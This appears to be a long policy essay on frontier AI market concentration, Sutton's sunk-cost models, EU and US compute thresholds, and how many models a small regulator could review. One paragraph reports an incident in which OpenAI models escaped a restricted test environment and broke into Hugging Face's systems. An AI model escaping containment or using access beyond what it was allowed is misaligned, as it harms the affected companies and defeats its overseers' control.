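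Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud services out of their analysis, but they agree that those markets look more concentrated than the market for models. So some of the disagreement is about which market to examine. If the market for models is competitive, chip owners may take the profits that developers would otherwise have made.

### The frontier and the capabilities behind it

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of better training methods that help to explain how the number of followers can grow while most of them still can't reach the frontier. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. After two years, a developer needs only an eighth as much to reach today's frontier (the access effect). But a developer that keeps its original budget can train a model that would have taken eight times as much compute with the old methods (the performance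 effect). Better methods therefore don't reduce the cost of staying at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues also note that large developers often discover new methods first, and may benefit from them before anyone else.

The economics of frontier AI favours a small number of developers. The fixed cost includes continuing research as well as a training run, and it is large compared with the cost of serving customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute. If about half of that was for research, its revenue of $68 billion a year could have covered the cost of serving its customers and two research budgets of that size, but not three. Salaries and other costs would reduce that number. Anthropic has only part of the market, so the whole market can support more than two such developers, but probably not dozens.

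The evidence that only one developer will survive is weak. The leading developers' products differ enough for several to attract customers, and Anthropic's prices were well above its serving costs. At least four companies have had a reasonable claim to the best model at some point. The frontier looks more like an oligopoly, a market with a few large suppliers, than a natural monopoly. This could change if AI-assisted research lets the leader get far ahead of its rivals, or if investors stop paying for research before developers can fund it from sales.

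The case for natural monopoly is much weaker for capabilities the frontier has already passed. The fixed cost of reproducing them falls quickly, and a company that uses published weights doesn't have to pay it at all, so many companies can compete on price and service. Vipra and Korinek expected this in 2023, so the two sides agree about most of the market.

They differ mainly on whether older models limit the power of frontier developers. Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. A company that wants help with routine letters may have few such tasks, but a bank that needs to find flaws in its software before criminals do may be willing to pay a great deal for a four-month advantage.

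### The remedies each side draws

Narechania's remedy for a natural monopoly is to regulate it as governments have regulated railways, electricity grids and telephone networks. A regulator limits prices and sets standards for the service. For AI, these standards could also restrict intrusive data collection and prevent discrimination against particular neighbourhoods.

Narechania and Sitaraman also propose industry-wide measures. A government could prohibit cloud companies from also selling models, or require them to treat all customers alike. It could offer a public alternative, or encourage user-owned cooperatives. They want such rules in place early, because lawsuits against individual companies take years and dominant firms can use the delay to entrench themselves.

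Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to keep the frontier AI market open to newcomers while treating its leading developers somewhat like public utilities. In their later paper, they discuss ways to ease competition, such as sharing data, helping customers switch between models and requiring developers to disclose research results. They acknowledge that greater openness could also create safety risks.

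Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing about market power for now. They argue that temporary monopoly profits reward innovation, and that competition from followers eliminates these profits before they do much harm. Utility regulation would require officials to decide what a good model should look like when even leading researchers disagree about the way forward. They also point out that utility regulation accepts a single supplier, whereas public alternatives and support for new companies are meant to create more suppliers, so a government can't sensibly pursue both aims at once.

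Their objection to price regulation is persuasive at the frontier. A regulator that set prices close to the cost of serving customers would leave developers unable to pay for research, and one that allowed for research would have to judge how much of it was worthwhile. With prices falling by 80 per cent in little more than two years, any fixed limit would soon be out of date. Rules that require cloud companies to treat developers equally don't have these problems. The case for them also doesn't depend on whether models are a natural monopoly, because they are meant to limit the power of companies that control chips and data centres.

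The legal scholar McNish (2026) complains that natural monopoly has become a "unicorn" that people can describe but never find in the real world. McNish proposes a five-part test for deciding which products to regulate as natural monopolies, and uses it to clarify the roles of other policies such as antitrust and non-discrimination rules.

Governments can regulate AI safety before this dispute is settled, since competition between developers does little to protect people who don't buy their products. Vipra and Korinek include safety among the standards that regulators should impose on leading developers, partly because weak competition gives customers less power to demand it. Goldstein and Salib, who think competition is strong, also want governments to regulate AI's most serious risks, including its use in biological weapons and cyberattacks.

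## Where the analogy with factories breaks down

The flour-mill managers Bain surveyed could estimate minimum efficient scale (MES) because they knew how to mill flour, and flour would be the same product the next year. A frontier developer doesn't know in advance what its next model will be able to do, and how much it needs to spend depends on what its rivals spend.

### Paying for quality

A developer that only wanted to sell more replies could run its current model on more chips. It trains a new model because customers may otherwise leave for a better one. Most of its fixed cost therefore goes toward improving quality rather than increasing output, and there is no obvious level of quality at which it can stop spending.

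In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton built a theory of industry structure around this difference. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that firms don't control their size. Examples are a licence fee and the cost of a plant of minimum efficient size (Polo, 2019, *Entry games and free entry equilibria*). Other sunk costs are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, as they do on advertising or research to make customers prefer their products.

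### When the cost of entry is fixed

Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, works through Sutton's model, starting with the exogenous case. Every firm must sink the same amount, σ, to enter, and customers spend a total of S whatever the price. If firms sell Q units altogether, the price is S/Q. A firm that sells q of them at a marginal cost of c earns

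(S/Q − c) × q

before paying for entry. Selling one more unit brings in the price but also lowers the price of the firm's other units, so its revenue rises by only S(Q − q)/Q². The firm expands until this equals c. If N identical firms all do so, the price settles at

cN/(N − 1)

Each firm takes in S/N and spends S(N − 1)/N² on production, which leaves S/N². New firms enter as long as this covers σ, so the number that fit is about

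N = √(S/σ)

If customers spend $100 billion and entry costs $1 billion, the market has room for ten firms. If customers spend $400 billion, it has room for only twenty, because more competitors mean lower prices. The markup over marginal cost is 11 per cent with ten firms and 5 per cent with twenty. We had to choose a margin to calculate MES, whereas here competition determines the margin.

### When firms choose how much to sink

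Now suppose firms can also win customers by spending on quality. Polo uses a simple model of Schmalensee's in which the price is fixed and a firm that spends A gets a market share of

A^γ ÷ (the sum of A^γ for all firms)

The exponent γ measures how strongly customers respond to spending. A firm that spends twice as much as a rival sells 1.4 times as much if γ is 0.5, and 2.4 times as much if γ is 1.25.

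Let G be the industry's gross profit, which is its revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Each firm raises its spending until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of gross profit. With N identical firms, this happens when each spends

A = γG(N − 1)/N²

For a given number of firms, spending on quality grows in proportion to the size of the market. The table shows how many firms can cover their costs if each must also pay $1 billion to enter.

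| Industry's gross profit | Firms if γ = 0.5 | Quality spending by each | Firms if γ = 1.25 | Quality spending by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5 | $0.8 billion | 2 | $3.1 billion |
| $100 billion | 50 | $1.0 billion | 4 | $23 billion |
| $1,000 billion | 500 | $1.0 billion | 4 | $234 billion |

When customers respond weakly, a bigger market attracts more firms of about the same size, but when they respond strongly, existing firms spend more and a fifth firm could not cover its costs. For any γ above 1, the number of firms cannot exceed γ/(γ − 1), which is 5 when γ is 1.25 and 3 when γ is 1.5.

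### The condition for a limit

Sutton later proved a more general result that doesn't depend on this formula. Suppose a firm that spends K times as much on quality as any rival can always earn at least a fraction δ of everything customers spend. Then at least one firm must have a substantial market share, however large the market becomes.

Let S be customers' total spending, and let δ be the share of it that a firm would earn by spending K times as much on quality as any rival. If the largest firm's share of sales is s, no firm can afford to spend more than sS on quality, so another firm could spend K times as much as any of them for KsS or less and earn δS. This would be profitable if s were less than δ/K, so the largest firm's share must be at least δ/K. For example, if spending twice as much as its rivals would earn a firm 20 per cent of customers' total spending, the largest firm must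 have at least 10 per cent of the market.

The limit also depends on how quickly quality becomes more expensive. In the version of Sutton's model that Ellickson presents, firms compete on output, and customers choose the product with the most quality per dollar. If the cost of quality rises with its βth power, the number of firms in a very large market approaches

1 + β/4 + √(β/2 + β²/16)

A very large market supports two firms when doubling quality quadruples the cost (β = 2), and five when doubling quality multiplies the cost by 128 (β = 7).

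Quality in AI may be much more expensive than that. In the earlier example of a power law, halving a model's prediction error took about a million (2^20) times as much compute. If customers valued a model in inverse proportion to its error, β would be 20, and even an enormous market would have room for only 11 developers. But customers may well value models differently. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) assumes that a model's economic value grows faster than its technical performance, which would lower both β and the number of developers.

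A limit on the number of firms isn't necessarily bad for customers. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, worked through an example of Sutton's model in which firms begin to compete on quality once the market supports about three of them. As the market grows further, the number of firms slowly falls and prices rise, but quality rises faster, so customers keep getting more for their money. In Etro's (2014) model, where research reduces costs, the number of firms also rises and then falls, but prices fall as the market grows.

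### Evidence from other industries

Sutton's evidence came from twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Large markets could support many competitors if firms advertised little, but remained concentrated if firms advertised heavily.

Ellickson made a similar comparison between two kinds of American food shop. Supermarkets compete by building bigger stores and stocking more products, while small grocery stores compete mainly on location. Ellickson estimated that a city's four leading supermarket companies will have at least 30 per cent of its supermarket sales, however large the city is. For grocery stores, the minimum was below 10 per cent. The supermarket minimum was about the same in 1998 as in 1972, so this concentration wasn't a passing stage in the industry's growth.

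Industries that spend heavily on research are a closer analogy to AI. *Price Competition and Market Structure* (Symeonidis, 1999) examines British manufacturing from 1958 to 1977. Larger markets were less concentrated in industries with exogenous sunk costs, but not in those that spent heavily on research or advertising.

High research spending alone doesn't produce this result. *Technological concentrations*, a Times Higher Education review of a later book by Sutton, notes that he put pharmaceuticals among the industries where firms gain relatively little leverage from research. One likely reason is that a better heart drug doesn't attract patients who need an antibiotic. By contrast, one training run can improve a general-purpose AI model's programming, translation and medical advice together. A developer that outspends its rivals might therefore take customers from all of them.

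### Which case fits AI?

If frontier AI has endogenous sunk costs, customers should be willing to pay much more for the best model, and market growth should lead to larger research budgets rather than more developers.

In *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026), the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that the best model earns much of a premium. A business customer can change supplier by editing a setting, and open-weight models limit what frontier developers can charge. *Up the Stack* (2026), an essay on the business of AI, also describes models as largely undifferentiated and cheap to switch between.

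Yet Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, while MiniMax charged $1.15 for its M2.5. Opus may cost more to run, but customers who thought the two models equally useful would have no reason to pay 22 times as much. Demand for the more expensive product was also strong, with Anthropic's revenue growing from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third.

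Easy switching is also compatible with endogenous sunk costs. If customers can switch instantly, a small lead in quality can win many of them, which is what a high γ means. Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves predict that developers will have to put every dollar they earn into the next training run. This is close to the right-hand side of the table, where each of four firms in a $100 billion market spends 94 per cent of its gross profit on quality.

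Their better argument is that many customers have little use for extra quality. A tax authority can use existing models to look for signs of fraud, but it must justify each decision legally and allow the taxpayer to appeal. A more capable model would do little to speed up those steps. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from an American think tank, leaves open how much of the market "good enough" models will take. If they take most of it, γ will be low for most customers, though it might remain high for programmers.

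The evidence on growth is mixed. The OECD finds that the number of developers whose models offer the best available combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years. That looks like the exogenous case, but a developer can join this group with a cheap model whose quality is well below the best. The largest developers' compute quadrupled in 2025, and no newcomer is known to have reached their scale.

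Anthropic's research budget has grown quickly, but not as quickly as its sales. Its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 15 times its 2025 revenue. If half its compute bill went on research, its research compute grew only about fivefold. If costs were purely endogenous, we would expect the research budget to keep up with gross profit. It may still catch up, since new data centres take time to build and Anthropic has already committed to far more compute.

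Endogenous sunk costs therefore seem to describe the frontier better than exogenous ones, since customers there pay for a lead and developers respond by spending more. We can't be confident of this until the market has grown for several more years. Exogenous sunk costs fit older capabilities better, because a follower knows what it has to build and roughly what that will cost.

### Money that doesn't come from customers

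In both versions of Sutton's theory, firms enter only if sales will cover their costs. But AI developers and their investors rely on guesses about sales many years away. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra cited forecasts that AI might underpin 7 to 10 per cent of the world's economic output within a decade, and thought these prospects explained why so many companies were willing to invest.

Investors' expectations can support many more developers than current sales would. If investors expect customers to spend ten times as much as they do now, about three times as many firms can enter under the square-root formula. If the investors are wrong, many of those firms will have to merge or close. The number of developers during a boom is therefore poor evidence of how many the market can sustain.

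Other developers don't need to sell their models. CNAS points out that a company can use AI internally, for instance to target advertisements better. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of middle-sized powers to fund an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier, partly as insurance in case the leading countries restrict access to theirs. Such a model could be worth its cost to the governments that funded it even if it earned no revenue. Some developers may also be competing for future gains much larger than today's market.

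### Scarce chips

The analogy with factories is strongest if a model is expensive to train but cheap to run, a premise that Goldstein and Salib dispute. Serving customers is a large expense even at great scale. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025 to about $8.4 billion. Its gross margin fell from 40 to 33 per cent over the same period. Growth wouldn't have reduced that margin if the cost of each reply had stayed the same relative to its price.

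Cheaper inference may not reduce total spending. Zhang and Zhang argue that when the price of inference falls, companies redesign their AI agents to reason for longer and use more tools. In their model, customers increase their use of compute by more than the price falls, so developers need more chips.

Developers can't always get those chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, found that production on TSMC's advanced N3 process had become the main constraint on AI. AI chips took 9 per cent of that production in 2025, and the firm expected that share to reach 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of raising prices until demand matches supply. Companies with long-standing contracts get chips that a newcomer might be unable to buy at the same price.

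When compute is scarce, expanding can raise a developer's average cost, when it would usually lower it. Suppose a developer has spent $5 billion on a model and has long-term contracts for $10 billion of compute to serve its customers. Its average cost is $1.50 per dollar of compute, valued at the contract price. If it doubles its output by buying short-term compute at twice that price, it spends another $20 billion and its average cost rises to $1.75. Its average cost would stay higher at least until it could sign more long-term contracts.

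### Scale that doesn't last

Because a model soon loses its commercial value, MES depends on time as well as on output. At a 10 per cent margin on serving costs, a developer must spend $50 billion on serving customers over the model's life to recover a fixed cost of $5 billion. That is $25 billion a year if the model stays competitive for two years, and an annual rate of $100 billion if it lasts six months.

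The shorter period may be more accurate for frontier models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

Zhang and Zhang call this pressure the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. They assume that customers care how good an AI model is compared with its competitors, so each developer's progress reduces the value of the others' models. Even the leader then loses money on an old model if it stops investing. The effect follows from that assumption, so their simulations illustrate it rather than test it.

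The British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, is a real example. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, it had spent everything it earned from the scanner on trying to stay ahead.

Money and chips don't guarantee a place at the frontier. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up despite almost unlimited resources. In the formulas, a dollar buys every developer the same amount of quality, but in practice some research teams get much more from it than others. A developer can therefore be well above any estimate of minimum efficient scale and still lose its customers to a smaller rival.

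### What a regulator can infer

MES is still useful for capabilities that already exist. The product is fixed and the methods are at least partly known, so a regulator can estimate how much it costs to reproduce a capability and how many developers could afford to do it. If that cost falls to an eighth in two years while customers spend the same amount, the square-root formula implies that the market could support almost three times as many developers. Open-weight models can increase the number of suppliers further.

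A regulator can use current research budgets and sales to estimate roughly how many frontier developers could cover their costs over the next year or so. It shouldn't assume that this number will grow with the market, because the developers may raise their budgets instead.

Cheaper compute is unlikely to bring many newcomers to the frontier. In Schmalensee's model, a developer's success depends on how much it spends compared with the others. If the price of chips halved, all developers would buy twice as many with the same budgets, leaving no more room for a newcomer than before.

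High concentration doesn't prove that competition is weak. A 1956 law led British manufacturers to abandon their cartels, and price competition increased. Symeonidis found that, as a result, the five largest firms' share of a typical industry with exogenous sunk costs rose by about 6 percentage points. Fewer firms could stay profitable at the lower prices. Similarly, if a government broke up a frontier developer, the separate parts might not all be able to afford to stay at the frontier.

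Finally, an estimate of how many developers the market can support doesn't identify them. The OECD found that a developer typically stays among those offering the best combinations of quality and price for only a few months.

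## Does having few developers make compute-based oversight easier?

A regulator that can't predict which developers will lead next year might still find them by looking for organisations that use enormous amounts of compute. If few organisations can afford that much, the regulator should have only a few to check.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the general case for compute-based oversight, which uses compute to decide which developers or models to scrutinise. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, apply it to compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin. Put together, their argument has four premises:

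1. A model needs a lot of compute to be dangerous.
2. Overseers can detect and measure that much compute.
3. Few organisations have it.
4. Authorities can act on those few.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would use a compute threshold only to pick out models for closer examination, and would then base the precautions each developer has to take on tests of what its model can do.

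Sastry and colleagues put the number of organisations at the frontier in the tens, but their argument also relies on the small number of suppliers. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced AI chips, depends on machines that only one company sells. Unlike data and algorithms, chips cannot be copied. Only one developer can use a chip at a time, and its owner can cut off any customer. A government could therefore work through chip makers and cloud companies even if there were hundreds of developers.

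### Danger below the threshold

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. Models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. None of these relationships is exact. Some abilities appear suddenly as errors shrink, and the risk from a given ability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society has prepared. If each step had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

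Specialised models are the clearest exception. ESM3, a biology model, took 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). That is a tenth of the European Union's threshold. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, tried to cover such models by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10^26 for most models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether this makes sense for specialised biological tools. These tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many organisations could cross a threshold low enough to cover them.

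Compute thresholds also miss some capable general-purpose models. By rough estimates, Grok 4 used about fifty times the EU's threshold in training compute, but Kimi K2.5, which matched its performance, fell below the threshold at a little over 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Sastry and colleagues accept that followers' costs keep falling, but expect the most capable models to come from a few developers as long as extra compute improves performance. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a dangerous capability requires a lot of compute when it is new, but not once followers can reproduce it.

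### Who can see the compute?

Large data centres are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Most of these are probably easy to identify from satellite images, though some could be underground or inside other industrial sites.

It is much harder to tell what the computers inside a data centre are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring and controlling chips. A power meter alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the data centre's operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer trying to disguise a training run. If it were wrong 5 per cent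 of the time in each direction and checked 2,000 large computing jobs, of which 100 were AI training, it would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 95 others.

Cloud companies have better evidence because they bill for chip time. Their records can show how many chip-hours a customer has used without revealing its code. But a developer that owns its chips has no billing records, and one that rents can split its work among several cloud companies. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips themselves would help with both problems. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

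For now, regulators depend on what developers tell them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported compute. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several campaign groups and researchers asked European leaders to create one in November 2026, objecting that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

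Outsiders can learn little about training compute without those declarations, as Epoch AI's estimates show. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP, but it couldn't confidently say they were.

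A regulator could instead monitor chip owners, but ownership is a weak signal of who trains frontier models. A register of the largest owners would include companies that use their chips mainly for other work, and would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the chips they use.

### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

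The count covers pre-training, post-training and the generation of synthetic training data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. Developers have since begun using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

The European Commission can consider more than compute when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. A developer can try to show that a model above the compute threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

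The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, although the EU postponed some other parts of the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission has been able to enforce the chapter since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

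California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish certain information about the model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used training costs to decide which developers it covered. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

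Even when regulators know who developed a model and have a law governing AI, it may be unclear whether that law applies. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developer was known, but it was unclear whether the EU's AI Act applied because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

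### How many models will cross a fixed threshold?

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is not a high financial barrier. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of that size would cost about $7 million, excluding research and staff. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They start from the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume developers will use 40 per cent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and count the models above each threshold. To allow for uncertainty, they repeat the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

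The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The totals include models released in earlier years.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 to 2023, all the actual counts fell within their ranges. This is a weak test, because they had used data from those years to build the model.

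The forecast also depends on how concentrated development will be. If the largest training run takes half of the year's training compute, there can be at most two runs of that size, but if it takes 5 per cent, there can be up to twenty. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, so they favour smaller shares for the largest run than a simple reading of past data would suggest. If newcomers at that scale remain as rare as in 2025, the number of models could be nearer the bottom of the forecast range.

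Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The database omits many lesser-known models, so both forecasts may be too low.

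Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Its list stops in mid-2025, so it can't confirm the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. The number that the EU regulates will differ from either count because its law doesn't apply to models available only in China, for example, and may not apply to video generators.

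Only 12 developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of those models. The number of models can therefore grow quickly while a regulator still has few organisations to deal with.

### Should the threshold move?

Whether a rising count is a problem depends on the purpose of the threshold. Regulators can raise it to reduce the work of oversight if models above 10^25 FLOP turn out to be harmless. But if these models were dangerous in 2024, most of them will still be dangerous when there are 165, and raising the threshold would exempt some of them from oversight.

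However, models below a fixed threshold can become more dangerous as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a regulator set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the regulator would have had to lower the threshold to about 10^24 by November 2026 to keep catching equally capable models. To keep pace with the largest training runs, which Heim and Koessler found were growing fourfold a year, it would have had to raise the threshold to about 2 × 10^26, more than 200 times the lower figure.

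Experts disagree even more widely about how much compute a training run must use before it should be prohibited altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Four of them set such a limit, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

European governments have mostly discussed raising the threshold. France and Germany pushed for this to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10^25 in September.

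A threshold that follows the frontier would keep the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model to date. Developers have given models between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest size about a tenth as much compute in total as the group above them, but each model is also about a tenth of the size. Each group therefore contains a similar number of models, so if the frontier and the threshold both rise tenfold, about as many models will exceed the threshold as before.

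But the workload stays steady only because the regulator stops overseeing developers behind the frontier. With Grok 4 as the largest model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and training Kimi K2.5 would have taken little more than a tenth of that.

If duties apply to developers, regulators don't need to count models. Once a company qualifies, a regulator can examine how it trains, tests and secures everything it makes, including models it never releases. California's revenue test, which does this in part, suits established developers such as Anthropic. But MiniMax, with revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, would have been exempt from the stricter duties no matter how capable its models were. Revenue is also a poor measure of a new developer that has raised billions of dollars but has nothing to sell yet.

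### Compute used after training

Training compute is fixed once a model is finished, but the model can still become more capable. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then runs it 1,000 times on each difficult problem and keeps the best answer. The system might perform as well as a much larger model, but its training compute would still be below the EU's threshold.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold rules nor the revoked American order bases any duties on inference compute. For illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that can reason for longer or make many attempts. A developer close to the training threshold therefore has an incentive to spend additional money on inference instead of training.

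Someone who downloads an open-weight model can make it more capable by giving it tools, memory and more time to work, and the model's developer may never know. Having few developers doesn't make it much easier to oversee these changes, because far more people can run a model than can train one.

Cloud companies could monitor inference as well as training. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and finds that companies already use the technology behind 15 of them. But these work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none would be adequate against a well-resourced government. Checking customers is also harder for inference, because a training run is one large job for one identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs.

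Regulators could also use a model's "reach", the number of people who use it, as an indicator of systemic risk. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have proposed this, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. It would identify popular models that use little training compute. But it would miss a model that ten people use to attack computer networks, and regulators can't measure reach until after a model is released.

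### What a short list makes possible

Having few developers helps most with close scrutiny, which takes skilled people a long time. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto a report.

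OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both arrangements are voluntary for the developers.

Embedded evaluators can learn things that no compute threshold would reveal, such as what a developer does with a model before release. But few people have the necessary skills, and METR is already working with both companies. Placing six evaluators at each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list would take 72 people.

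The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Two months later, the New York Times reported that the AI Office's safety unit had about 40. With so few staff, the Commission handles cases individually. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as its first choice and formal powers as a fallback. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed in response. It would struggle to question a hundred developers in such detail.

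A small number of developers can also reach agreements more easily, though competition law may restrict such agreements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

### A regulator with six teams

Suppose a regulator has 36 staff in six teams, and a thorough safety review takes one team three months. The regulator can complete 24 reviews a year. The table compares that capacity with the number of new models that would need a review under three thresholds, using Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. For the two fixed thresholds, the number of new models is the increase in the total from one year to the next.

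| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest | Reviews possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 24 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 | 24 |

With the EU's threshold, the regulator starts 2026 with no backlog and ends 2028 with 48 models waiting, which is two years' work. It could shorten each review instead, but by 2028 a team would have only about six weeks per model. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would postpone the problem until 2028.

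On the median forecast, the six teams could complete the reviews under the moving threshold with time to spare every year. At the top of the 90 per cent range, the threshold would require 29 reviews in 2026 and 35 in 2028, more than the teams could manage.

These figures assume that each model needs only one review. If every model above 10^25 FLOP also needed a month of a team's time each year, the 77 models forecast for the end of 2026 would take 77 months of team time a year, more than the 72 that six teams can provide.

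Now suppose the regulator assigns its teams to developers. Five teams could each work permanently at one of the five largest developers, however many models those developers release. A team that knows a developer's methods should be able to review that developer's next model faster, since successive models have much in common. The regulator would need either the legal power to place a team at a developer or the developer's permission.

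The sixth team could examine followers. It could start with open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5, which it can download and test without asking anyone.

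## Do fewer competitors take more care?

A regulator can examine each developer closely when there are only a few. Developers might also be more careful, since a company with few rivals has less to lose by stopping to test a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that a developer that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Several theorists have tried to work out how this pressure depends on the number of competitors.

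### Racing to be first

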